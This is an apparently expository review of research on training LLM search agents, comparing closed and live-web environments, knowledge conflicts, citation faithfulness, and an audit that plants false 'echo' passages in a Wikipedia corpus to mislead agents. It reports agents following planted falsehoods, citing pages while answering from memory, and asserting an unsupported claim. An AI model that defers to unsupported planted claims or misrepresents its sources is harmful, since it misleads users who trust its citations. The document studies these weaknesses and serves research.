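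The comparison also leaves out image search, one of the agent's two tools. Live image search was too slow and expensive, so both copies of the agent used stored results, including in the tests.

Yan and colleagues credit the transfer partly to their reward. Before training, they had the model try each question eight times without tools, and labeled the question as needing a search if every attempt failed. The reward depends 70% on the answer, 10% on format, and 20% on whether the agent followed the label, searching when the question needed it and answering directly when it didn't. An agent can therefore earn some credit for a sensible search even when Wikipedia lacks the answer.

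Their tests suggest that this term had little effect on accuracy. An agent trained without it averaged 52.6%, compared with 52.8% for one trained with it. The term mainly affected how often the agent searched, since the agent trained without it used a tool on at least 99% of the questions in every test.

In another test, Yan and colleagues ran the trained agent's queries for 246 questions on both Google and the local search system. The agent answered 64.1% of the questions correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the local ones. They take this as proof that the agent had not adapted its queries to the local system. The queries do work on Google, but a better search engine with far more pages might raise the score even for mediocre queries. Comparing them with queries from the copy trained on the live web would have been more informative.

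### Worlds that exist nowhere else

A drawback of training on Wikipedia is that the model may be able to answer many of the questions without searching. The Qwen Team avoids this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* by inventing the facts.

To build a fictional world, the team collects real documents from some field and uses them as a pattern for a made-up database. A language model fills the database with 300 to 500 rows of consistent facts. A program runs a query on it to get an answer, and a question is written to fit that answer. During training, the simulator writes search results and web pages that fit a short description of the world, adding details where necessary. The team built about 1,000 of these worlds. One includes a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented phone models. In another, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030.

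Because the facts are invented, the agent can't answer from memory and has to search. The invented facts are also meant to stay separate from real ones, but the separation isn't quite complete. An agent that memorized the invented smartphone ranking would have a false belief about real companies, although only about a future year.

The team tested its agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that each ask for a table of facts gathered from the web. Item F1 scores the individual cells of the table, and row F1 scores whole rows:

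| Model | Item F1 before | Item F1 after | Row F1 before | Row F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 34.0 | 50.3 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 397 billion parameters | 70.1 | 74.0 | 45.7 | 51.7 |

These are large gains on real search tasks for agents that had practiced only in fictional worlds, especially for the smaller model.

The team also trained a copy of the smaller model on a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, the live-trained agent reached an item F1 of 45.6, compared with 50.3 for the agent in the fictional worlds. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Yan and colleagues. No website contains the answers to questions about a fictional world, so the live-trained agent must have practiced on different questions. Its lower score could be due to those questions, the search engine, or both.

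In another experiment, the team trained the same 35-billion-parameter model only to predict how an environment would respond to an action, such as a search or a terminal command. The model called no tools during this training, yet its item F1 on WideSearch rose from 33.4 to 46.2, slightly above the score of the agent trained on live search. Higher WideSearch scores therefore don't necessarily come from practice at searching.

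Training with a simulator doesn't always help. On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step tasks across 32 software applications, training with an ordinary simulator lowered the smaller model's score from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator had detailed instructions about the environment and the errors to introduce, the score rose to 36.1. The search experiments used only a simulator with such instructions, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed to the search results.

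### What an environment teaches about reading

Those instructions explain the earlier difference in page openings. With complete answers kept out of the snippets, the agent in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per question to 4.0. The live-trained agent, which could often answer from snippets alone, fell to 1.5. Both agents ended up making about 3.5 searches per question.

The difference seems to have persisted outside the fictional worlds. The Qwen Team plots these counts for WideSearch, and both agents start from about the same values, as expected if they took the same test.

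Each habit suited the environment where the agent learned it. If a snippet contains the answer, opening the page takes time and earns no extra reward. But a snippet is a poor basis for judging a source, because it usually omits the author, the evidence for a claim and any correction further down the page. Training on the live web gave this agent fewer chances to notice these details.

However, the agent trained in the fictional worlds may have learned to read more without becoming more skeptical. It opened pages because they contained facts that the snippets had left out, and every page it opened in training was true within its world.

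An agent trained on a local corpus can open pages as rarely as one trained on the live web. In *SearchGym*, Zhang and colleagues report that ASearcher, an earlier search agent, opened 0.07 pages per question when trained on the live web and 0.03 when trained on a local corpus. Their own agent, trained in an invented world, opened 0.90. How often an agent opens pages seems to depend more on whether the search results alone are enough to earn the reward than on whether they come from the live web.

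### Does it matter whether the pages are real?

Zhang and colleagues' tiny world has about 3,600 invented entities, such as people, cities and organizations, with one article about each. Each article uses one of several web-page layouts. Following chains of 1 to 12 links between entities produces over 41,000 questions. For some, the agent must compare the ends of two chains, for example to work out which of two people is older.

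The agent receives snippets with web addresses and has to choose which articles to open. It starts with the easier questions, and its reward is the F1 score of its final answer. Choosing what to open seems to be useful practice. When Zhang and colleagues instead supplied full articles with every search, the agent's score on GAIA, a set of difficult research questions, fell from 42.7% to 35.9%.

They tested their agent with live search on GAIA and on xbench-DeepSearch, another set of hard questions. The table compares it with the two ASearcher agents, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An agent gets credit for a question if at least one of its four attempts is correct:

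| Agent | Search in training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Local corpus | 26.2% | 43.0% | 7.0 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 38.8% | 32.0% | 5.9 |
| SearchGym | Invented world | 42.7% | 49.0% | 3.7 |

On GAIA, SearchGym's lead over the live-trained agent is four questions out of 103, which could easily be luck. Its 17-point lead on xbench-DeepSearch is more convincing. The two ASearcher rows compare closed and live training within one method, and neither has a consistent advantage. Live training is well ahead on one test and well behind on the other, and the averages are within a point of each other.

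Transfer in the opposite direction, from the live web to a closed environment, was poor. Zhang and colleagues tested their 7B agent and a live-trained ASearcher agent of the same size on questions about their invented world that neither had seen. Their agent answered 71.6% of the simple questions and 41.1% of the complex ones, while the ASearcher agent answered 24.5% and 7.2%. Their agent had an advantage because it had practiced on the same articles with similar questions. The ASearcher agent also couldn't rely on remembered facts, which may have contributed to its scores elsewhere.

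Qu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *LiteResearcher* and filled their closed environment with real pages. A language model writes questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, and a filter removes any that are ambiguous or hard to verify. The researchers save related pages found by a live search engine for each remaining question. They then delete the article the question came from, so that the agent has to find the answer elsewhere. Training rewards correct answers and moves on to harder questions as the agent improves.

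Deleting the source makes the agent look further, but the agent then often has to rely on other accounts of the same fact, and some of these may be copies of the deleted article. The reward is the same whether the agent finds an independent account or a copy.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter agent scored 71.3% on GAIA and 78.0% on xbench-DeepSearch with live search. AgentCPM-Explore, an agent of the same size trained on the live web, scored 63.9% and 70.0%. Qu and colleagues conclude that local training "matches or exceeds online training". But different developers trained the two agents with different questions and methods, so the training environment may not explain the gap.

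The agent also had some indirect experience of the live web. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate examples from Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent whose training had ended on the live web. It scored 55.6% on GAIA after this stage, and practice in the closed environment added the remaining 15.7 points. This is strong evidence that such practice improves live search. It doesn't show that an agent can do without live training altogether, since the examples may have passed on some of what Tongyi DeepResearch learned on the web.

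As in the Qwen Team's fictional worlds, the agent opened more pages as training went on, and it did the same on GAIA. In one published rollout, it had to name an author from six clues, including a recurring nightmare about a wolf and parents who belonged to the National Rifle Association. After ruling out more than 20 candidates, it searched for the nightmare and found an interview with the novelist Melissa Marr, the correct answer. It then checked the other clues.

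The agent searched well, but it checked its answer less carefully than it appeared to. The clue mentions both parents, yet the agent marked it as confirmed after finding an interview that mentions only Marr's father as an NRA member. Qu and colleagues describe the evidence as coming from six independent sources, but at least two of them are interviews with Marr herself. She may be the best source on her own childhood nightmares, but the agent was checking whether she fitted the question, and the task didn't require it to check whether a page was reliable.

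### Finishing on the live web

Some developers start in closed environments and move to the live web only at the end. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which had introduced ZeroSearch a few months earlier, describes this approach in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). Its agent has 30.5 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active per token.

The team uses three kinds of environment. In the first, a model writes plans and actions from what it already knows and receives no response. In the second, searches run on a local copy of Wikipedia from 2024. The third is the real web. The first two supply many cheap examples for the early stages of training. The team also tests its methods on the Wikipedia copy, which it compares to a wind tunnel, before starting reinforcement learning on the real web. The final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

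The team reports that the reward rose similarly on the Wikipedia copy and on the real web. This supports the wind-tunnel comparison, because it suggests that a training method that works in one will work in the other. The curves don't show whether an agent learns the same habits in both. The team says that simulated environments have a "notable sim-to-real gap", but it does not compare its final agent with one that stopped before the live stage. The value of that stage is therefore unknown.

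Even on the live web, the team shields the agent from some technical failures. Its software stores results, retries failed requests and switches to a backup service when a search engine is down. These measures make training more reliable by protecting the agent from outages, but they do nothing about false pages. That is probably the right choice if the agent is meant to learn from the web as it is.

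In an earlier project, *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with live search from the start, using an F1 reward. They called training in real web environments "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. Their main evidence came from comparisons with agents trained on Wikipedia. On Bamboogle, for example, DeepResearcher answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for R1-Searcher and 57.6% for the better of two Search-R1 agents.

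In this test, the Search-R1 agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia, while R1-Searcher used web search restricted to English Wikipedia. The agents had also trained on different questions. DeepResearcher's lead therefore reflects more than its training environment. The later experiment by Yan and colleagues changed only the text search and found a gap of less than two points, though the experiment was short. Live training may well have advantages, but on this evidence it is hard to say that accuracy requires it.

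Zheng and colleagues also describe behaviors that would matter more for skepticism. In one rollout, the agent finds the correct answer with its first tool call and keeps searching to verify it. In another, it declines to answer because it hasn't found what it was looking for. These are single examples, and the reward doesn't explain the second, since declining gets an F1 score of zero. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that current question-answering metrics don't account for such honesty.

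A stronger claim for the live web comes from Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Pangu DeepDiver*. They argue that questions based on Wikipedia mostly teach an agent to gather evidence, whereas the open web also makes it resolve contradictions, filter out noise and correct its own mistakes. Their training questions come partly from pages retrieved for real users. One asks how much an ordinary adult who is 125 cm tall has to pay for a Halloween night ticket at a Shenzhen amusement park. (The height looks like a trap, because amusement parks often sell children's tickets by height.)

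Shi and colleagues report that their questions and the open web together support these behaviors better than a "clean" Wikipedia environment. This is plausible, since an agent can't practice resolving contradictions if it never encounters any. But an agent can discuss a contradiction at length and still believe the wrong page. The training reward depends mainly on the final answer, with a bonus when searching solves a question that the agent couldn't solve without it. The agent would learn good judgment from this reward only on questions where believing the wrong page leads to the wrong answer, and it isn't clear how many of those there were.

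### Skepticism barely affects these scores

All of these experiments measure how often an agent gives the right answer. Rare false pages affect that score as little as they affect the reward in Wikipedia training. If an agent finds a convincing false answer on 3 of 100 questions, believing it lowers the score by at most three points. When an agent gets about half of 100 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about five points, so a difference in how well two agents recognize false pages would be almost impossible to detect.

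The share of questions with a convincing false answer could be higher than that on some tests. But nobody planted false pages in the tests described here, so the share depends on what the web happened to contain, and the developers don't report it.

One of the tests, Seal-0, comes closer to measuring skepticism, because web searches for its questions tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. Qu and colleagues' agent scored 41.8% on it, leading the live-trained AgentCPM-Explore by only 1.3 points, compared with 7.4 on GAIA and 8 on xbench-DeepSearch. The lead was even smaller, 0.4 points, on Frames, a set of multi-hop questions that wasn't designed around conflicting sources, so the small lead on Seal-0 may not mean that live training helps when sources disagree. Both agents also failed on more than half of the Seal-0 questions, and a failure could come from believing a false page or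 from never finding a good one.

Training on the live web may also expose an agent to fewer conflicts than one would expect. Before training DeepResearcher, Zheng and colleagues removed questions that were highly subjective or whose answers change over time. This was reasonable, because such questions make the reward unreliable. But outdated pages are among the most common false evidence on the web, and an agent trained without time-sensitive questions has less need to notice a page's date.

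The agents don't always see the full pages either. In DeepResearcher, a separate model reads each page and passes on whatever seems relevant to the question. Tongyi DeepResearch's tool for visiting pages also returns a summary, as does the one that Qu and colleagues describe. Summaries save space, since web pages can be very long, but the agent won't know about the advertisements, missing author or sensational headlines that might have made it suspicious unless the summary mentions them. Even an agent trained on the live web could therefore see mostly tidy text.

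Developers of closed environments often guarantee that the pages agree. Zhang and colleagues write their articles and questions from the same set of facts, and the Qwen Team requires each of its worlds to be consistent. The Qwen Team says that its agents learn to compare several sources, and the WideSearch results suggest that they become better at combining partial information. But in a consistent world, comparing two sources can fill a gap but never reveal that one of them is wrong.

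Closed training may therefore pass on almost all of an agent's search skill and none of its skepticism, or live training may produce no more skepticism than closed training does. The accuracy scores fit either possibility. Yan and colleagues' two copies would suit a test with planted false pages, since they differ only in where they ran their text searches during training.

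## When a document contradicts the agent's memory, which one wins?

Accuracy on ordinary questions reveals little about how an agent weighs evidence, so researchers study knowledge conflicts, in which a document and the model's parametric memory support different answers. The agent's final answer then indicates which source it followed.

### How much weight should the document get?

Suppose memory is right with probability *m* and the document with probability *r*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that their wrong answers are spread evenly over the same alternatives. When the two disagree, the odds for the document over memory are

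r(1 − m) / (m(1 − r))

The numerator is the chance that the document is right and memory is wrong, and the denominator is the chance of the reverse. With *m* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.95, the odds are 0.285 to 0.035, or about 8 to 1 in favor of the document. If *r* drops to 0.6, the odds are 0.18 to 0.28, or about 0.64 to 1, so memory is more likely to be right.

An agent that learned to follow documents in the first setting and kept doing so in the second would be right 60% of the time, when it could have been right 70% of the time by ignoring the documents.

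The odds compare only two answers, and both can be wrong. With *r* = 0.6 and ten possible wrong answers, memory is right in 49% of disagreements, the document in 32% and neither in 19%. The agent may therefore do best to search again or decline to answer, though outcome rewards discourage declining. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent abstains 5 to 15 percentage points less often than the model it started from.

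The assumptions are easy to break. Language models learn from Wikipedia, so their memory can share a mistake with a Wikipedia passage. Because shared mistakes look like agreement, agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, and the remaining disagreements are more informative. If memory repeats four fifths of the document's errors in the first setting, the odds for the document rise from 8 to 1 to 26 to 1. In self-search, the "document" is the agent's own memory, so agreement between them is no evidence that the answer is right. Wrong answers are also not spread evenly when someone deliberately writes a false page and picks the most believable lie.

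The largest simplification is to treat *m* and *r* as fixed. A model's memory is more accurate about capital cities than about minor footballers, and it becomes less accurate as the world changes. An agent needs an estimate for the specific question and page it is looking at, since an average over all questions and pages can mislead it badly.

### Tests with altered documents

Longpre et al. (2021) introduced a test called an entity swap. They took a question and a passage that answers it, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, and checked which name the model gave. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which studies the same conflict, describes how the field has since distinguished it from conflicts between documents and from conflicts within a model's own memory, where rephrasing a question changes the answer. Some researchers have looked for the cause in the model's attention heads,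 the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads seemed to promote the context and others memory. But Li et al. (2025) found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one head isn't a dependable way to make a model rely on either source.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, give more recent measurements. They tested ordinary retrieval-augmented models, not search agents. One of their three question sets uses entity swaps. For the other two, they chose questions on which models have strong memories, had GPT-4 rewrite the answer in the passage, and checked the results by hand. The table shows how often each model gave the altered document's answer:

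| Model | NQ-Swap | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 66.8% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 70.2% | 72.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

The models followed the document in most cases, and the newer ones did so more often. Not all of the other answers came from memory, because the test requires an exact match and a model can also give an answer that matches neither the document nor its memory.

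Yu and colleagues wanted the numbers to be higher. Their method, FIDES, computes the model's scores for the next token twice, with and without the document, and combines them:

final score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without it

Suppose the remembered answer scores 2.5 with the document and 4 without it, while the document's answer scores 2 with it and 0 without it. The model would normally choose the remembered answer, since 2.5 is higher than 2. The adjustment adds α times the change in each answer's score when the document is included. With α = 0.5, the remembered answer falls to 1.75 and the document's answer rises to 3, so the model chooses the document's answer. FIDES sets α separately for each token and makes it larger where the document changes the model's computation most. On NQ-Swap, it raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 70.2% to 88.2%.

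But the altered documents are false, so a higher score on this test means more false answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES "can faithfully follow wrong evidence". They call a model's failure to follow the document "stubborn hallucination", which is a fair description if the document is, say, a company's current refund policy, but in these tests a model that didn't follow the document often answered correctly.

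### Trained agents rarely keep the old answer

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, ran a similar test on trained search agents. They took questions that an agent had searched for and answered correctly, replaced the fact containing the answer in the retrieved text, and counted how often the agent kept its original answer. "Prompted" in the table means the same model with a search tool but no reinforcement learning:

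| Model and question set | Prompted | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 7.9% | 5.0% |

Search-R1 agents gave up a correct answer about 95% of the time. They kept correct answers slightly less often than the untrained models did, but each model was tested on the questions it had answered correctly, so the two sets of questions differ. Cheng and colleagues consider a low retention rate good because it suggests that the agent's answers depend on evidence, but the same rate is alarming for someone worried about false pages.

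The fact that the Search-R1 agent seldom kept its answer is less alarming than it looks, because these agents often had no correct answer in memory. Without searching, the untrained 7B model answered only 21.2% of Natural Questions correctly. If the Search-R1 agent remembered the answers to a third of the test questions and kept its answer only on those, it would have stood by its memory on about one in seven of them, which is still not often. An agent that drops its old answer also hasn't necessarily adopted the planted one.

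The results don't show what the closed training environment contributed, because every agent in the comparison used the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot and the habit predated training.

### What reinforcement learning does to a prior

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the effect of training more directly, in a text game simple enough to calculate the right response. A key usually opens a locked chest but fails one time in five through bad luck. In some games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. The agent's experience favors the key, and each failure is evidence against it. If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, the probability of a changed lock after *k* failures is

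π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν = 0.05, π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On its last try, the agent wins with probability π if it uses the hammer and 0.8 × (1 − π) if it uses the key, so it should switch to the hammer once π passes about 0.44.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a player that switched to the hammer with probability π(k) after k failures. The models learned to do the same, giving the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning on wins and losses then changed these figures to 10% and 77%, making the models more decisive in both directions but less well calibrated.

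If search agents respond the same way, outcome rewards will push them toward always following documents, even when documents are only slightly more reliable than memory.

Training can also fail to teach the right response when the model rarely tries it. The researchers made the switch rarer in the original games and repeated the experiment. When it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. A group of attempts at the same problem can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. A run needed about 35 such groups to have an even chance of learning it. Whether the switch is too rare to learn therefore depends on the amount of training. With four or eight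 times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

For a search agent, rejecting a page is the rare action. Suppose a training run is the size of ZeroSearch's, with 12,800 questions and five rollouts each, and 3% of the questions come with a convincing false page. If the agent rejects the page and answers correctly in 1% of rollouts on those questions, the run will contain about 19 groups from which the agent could learn to do so. The threshold of 35 comes from tiny models playing a puzzle game and won't carry over exactly, but the agent may have few chances to learn. If every page is true, it will have no chances, however long the training lasts.

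The game also gives some reason for optimism. In runs where the model learned to switch, it usually did so for all nine pairs of obstacles and tools in the test, including some where it had almost never tried the alternative. A habit of checking pages might spread the same way once checking had worked for an agent often enough.

### Searching when memory is enough

An agent can avoid some conflicts by not searching when it already knows the answer. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *AdaSearch* whether search agents can tell when they know it. They asked each agent to answer from memory alone and counted a search as unnecessary if that answer was correct. Across seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent searched on every question, though it could answer 27.6% of them from memory. Outcome rewards can also produce the opposite failure, in which agents answer from memory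 when the question needs outside information (*Beyond Outcome Reward*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues score these decisions with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of decisions not to search in which memory was right. Recall is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent didn't search. An agent that always searches therefore scores 0. An agent that never searches has 100% recall, so if it is right 27.6% of the time, its F1 score should be about 43%, but the paper lists 27.6%. This makes the paper's comparisons with agents that never search look more favorable than they should.

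AdaSearch trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model practices each question both with and without a search tool and earns a reward for a correct answer. Lin and colleagues then sample several answers from memory for each question and label memory sufficient if at least half are correct. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether its memory is sufficient, outputs yes or no, and earns a reward for matching the label. Given a new question, the trained agent makes this decision first, then either answers from memory or searches.

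A 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained with AdaSearch had a decision score of 54.0%, compared with 0.1% for Search-R1, but its accuracy was lower, at 36.0% compared with 38.1%. Deducting 0.05 from the reward for each search instead gave a lower decision score (47.3%) and lower accuracy (33.2%) than AdaSearch. AdaSearch's precision was only 45.1%, meaning that when the agent chose to rely on its memory, the memory was wrong more than half the time.

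Lin and colleagues also placed a harmful, misleading document at the top of the first search results. It misled the Search-R1 agent in 91.7% of tests and the AdaSearch agent in 76.7%. The AdaSearch agent seems to have done better mostly because it searched less often, in 80% of tests compared with 97%, and not because it was more skeptical of what it found. If the document could mislead only an agent that searched, it succeeded in about 95% of the tests in which the Search-R1 agent searched and 96% of those in which the AdaSearch agent did.

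### Did the answer come from the source?

Even when the document and memory agree, it matters which one the agent used. A user who sees a cited page will assume that the answer came from it, but an outcome reward is the same whether the agent read the answer or remembered it. Memory can account for many correct answers. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks without any retrieved text, and DeepSeek answered 36.65% correctly and Qwen3-32B 18.58%. When an agent remembers the answer to a question, it could still search, ignore the results, answer from memory and cite a page.

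Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, divided faithfulness into three links. A language model judged whether the agent's reasoning after each search used the retrieved text, and whether each query followed from the reasoning before it. A program checked whether the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. These are the results for 7-billion-parameter agents on HotpotQA:

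| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning uses results | Query follows reasoning | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% | 81.7% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 23.6% | 82.7% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 58.6% | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% | 25.6% | 48.5% |

ReSearch and DeSA are two other search agents trained with outcome rewards. All four agents have similar accuracy but differ greatly in faithfulness. Search-R1 was somewhat more faithful on the simpler Natural Questions, where 68.5% of its reasoning used the search results.

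An agent can score low without contradicting its evidence. With the format reward, Search-R1 often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had read, and then had to answer when it ran out of searches. Skipping that discussion lowered the score even if the results influenced the answer. An agent can also score high by summarizing a page neatly while relying on memory for its answer.

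Deleting the evidence gives a better idea of what caused the answer. Cheng and colleagues remove the retrieved text just before the agent answers, leave its reasoning in place and see whether the answer changes. They train an internal measure to predict whether the answer will change, and use it to reward reliance on evidence. People who checked the correct answers the trained agent gave after searching judged 84.2% to be supported, so about one in six still lacked adequate support.

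Live search doesn't solve this problem. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on the live web with outcome rewards alone. They broke difficult questions into an average of 10.1 facts that a full answer should establish. The pages the agent cited supported an average of 6.2 of these facts before reinforcement learning and 5.3 afterward. The average number of cited pages fell from 3.8 to 3.5. Accuracy on BrowseComp, the test that supplied these questions, nevertheless rose from 12.2% to 16.0% at the context length used in training. The agent had learned to work from a few of the clues and skip the rest. With twice the context, which allowed more checking, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 18.9%.

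Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) give an example of a skipped clue in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. One question depends on identifying the oldest Catholic university that fits its description. The right university was Villanova, but Search-R1 settled on the University of Pennsylvania, asserted without evidence that it was "a Catholic institution", and stopped searching. The agent made up this claim itself rather than taking it from a misleading page.

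### When following the document is right

Suppose an agent remembers that the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl in the 2017 season. One page correctly reports that they won again in February 2025. Another incorrectly reports that they won in February 2023, when they lost the game. Both pages clearly contradict the agent's memory. An agent that always follows documents will accept the false page, and one that always trusts its memory will reject the true one.

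To choose well, the agent needs evidence about the page, such as its date, its publisher or an independent report of the same game. Consider a mixture of two kinds of page, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%, with a memory that is right 70% of the time. The table shows how often three agents would be right:

| Share of reliable pages | Always uses memory | Always follows the page | Follows only reliable pages |
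|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 70% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| 10% | 70% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

Telling reliable pages from unreliable ones adds five percentage points to the agent's reward when the two are evenly mixed, but only one when 90% of pages are reliable.

Giving the agent a general preference for documents or memory doesn't solve the problem. *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a training method that encourages a model to follow its documents with one that strengthens its reliance on memory when documents mislead. The models received the documents directly, so they didn't have to search. When a document conflicted with memory, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.3 with the first method and 78.2 with the second. When documents conflicted with each other, it scored 77.8 with the first and 74.8 with the second. With ordinary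 outcome training on both kinds of conflict, it scored 74.2 on conflicts with memory and 78.4 on conflicts between documents.

Ma and colleagues also trained the model on one kind of conflict and then the other, and it did better on whichever came last. When conflicts between documents came last, it scored 79.7 on those and 69.2 on conflicts with memory. When conflicts with memory came last, it scored 70.8 on conflicts between documents and 77.3 on conflicts with memory.

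## Are agents trained on clean text easier to mislead?

Tests of knowledge conflict usually alter a document after the agent has found it, or give the model the document directly. On the web, a false claim can also affect which documents the agent finds, because copies of it take up places in the search results. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li plant copies of false claims in the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot and test trained and untrained models on the result. Their audit comes closest to showing whether training on clean text makes search agents easier to mislead.

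### One false date in eight copies

One question in the audit asks when the person for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery's Wikipedia article names William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article gives the year as 1887. Yang and colleagues left both articles in place and added eight short passages that give the year as 1890. They call these passages echoes because all eight paraphrase the same claim without evidence. Search-R1 searched for Flannery, received three of the echoes and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

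The full audit has 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the agents work under Search-R1's usual limits of three passages per search and four searches. For each question, a language model wrote short passages that state an answer without supporting it. The researchers added one, three or eight of them to the corpus, in either a true or a false version. The two versions have the same wording apart from the answer, so an agent can't recognize the false ones by their style. (A simple word-based classifier did only a little better than guessing at telling them apart.)

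Deference is the share of questions answered correctly on the clean corpus that switch to the planted answer. One echo overturned 29–48% of correct answers across three Qwen models and Search-R1. Eight echoes overturned 58–73% across all five untrained models (those without reinforcement learning for search) and seven trained agents. Larger models did no better. With eight echoes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model deferred on 63% and the 7-billion-parameter version on 61%.

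True echoes had just as large an effect. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. In both cases the agents followed unsupported claims, a habit that training would often reward in a corpus where nearly every claim is true.

These results may apply less well to the web, where copied news stories would seldom fit a question as neatly as the echoes do. An echo puts Flannery, Hearst and the date in a single passage, whereas the real evidence is spread over two articles, so the echo matches the question better than any genuine passage does. The samples are also small, because the agents answered few questions correctly to begin with. The published percentages work out to 198 correct answers on the clean corpus for the untrained 7B model and 295 for Search-R1, so the difference in deference between the two has a standard error of more than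 four points.

### How echoes keep the evidence out of sight

Echoes fill the top search results and lead the agent to stop searching sooner. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether each rollout had retrieved the deciding passage, such as the one in Hearst's article. The table covers questions that each agent answered correctly on the clean corpus. The trained agent is the same 7B Qwen model after reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward:

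| | Untrained, one echo | Untrained, eight echoes | Trained, one echo | Trained, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the deciding passage | 52.6% | 20.1% | 72.0% | 31.2% |
| Deference when it did | 39.2% | 30.8% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Deference when it didn't | 52.2% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 81.9% |

Across all three agents, including one trained with a penalty for wrong answers, evidence reach fell from 53–72% at one echo to 20–31% at eight. Deference at eight echoes was 25–34% when the agent had the deciding passage and 70–85% when it didn't. The researchers conclude that agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that the problem is finding it.

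The conclusion is partly right, but the rollouts that reached the evidence may simply have involved easier questions. For the untrained model at eight echoes, they also number only about 40. A better test is to make an agent search more and see what happens. Yang and colleagues did this with Search-R1 by refusing any answer before the third search. They also hid passages it had already seen, in both conditions below:

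| Search-R1 | Free to stop | At least three searches |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the evidence, eight echoes | 14.0% | 29.5% |
| Deference, one echo | 40.3% | 20.2% |
| Deference, three echoes | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| Deference, eight echoes | 64.4% | 55.5% |
| Correct answers, eight echoes | 7.3% | 11.0% |

The first and last rows cover all 1,114 questions. Forcing the agent to keep searching halved its deference at one echo without any retraining, so stopping too soon explains much of its apparent gullibility there. At eight echoes, forced searching doubled its evidence reach but reduced deference by only nine points. Raising the search limit from four to eight had even less effect, and Search-R1 still stopped after about two searches.

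An agent can also waste its extra searches. Another question asks who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*. The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes name Tim Hanseroth, his twin and bandmate. Search-R1 used its second search to look up "Tim Hanseroth", found that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile, and treated this as confirmation. The result made the claim plausible, but the agent needed the article about the song to check it.

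The corpus gives agents little evidence for judging a passage beyond the text itself. To doubt the 1890 date, an agent that has read several passages giving 1890 and one giving 1887 would have to notice that the 1890 passages paraphrase each other, or that none of them explains where its date comes from.

### The same models before and after training

Yang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning amplifies deference. Their main evidence is that Search-R1 deferred on 48% of questions at one echo and 66% at eight, four to five points more than the model it was trained from. They seem to have compared it with the right model, because the Search-R1 agent in the audit reproduces the 38.5% average that Jin, Yoon and colleagues report for the version trained from Qwen's instruction-tuned model.

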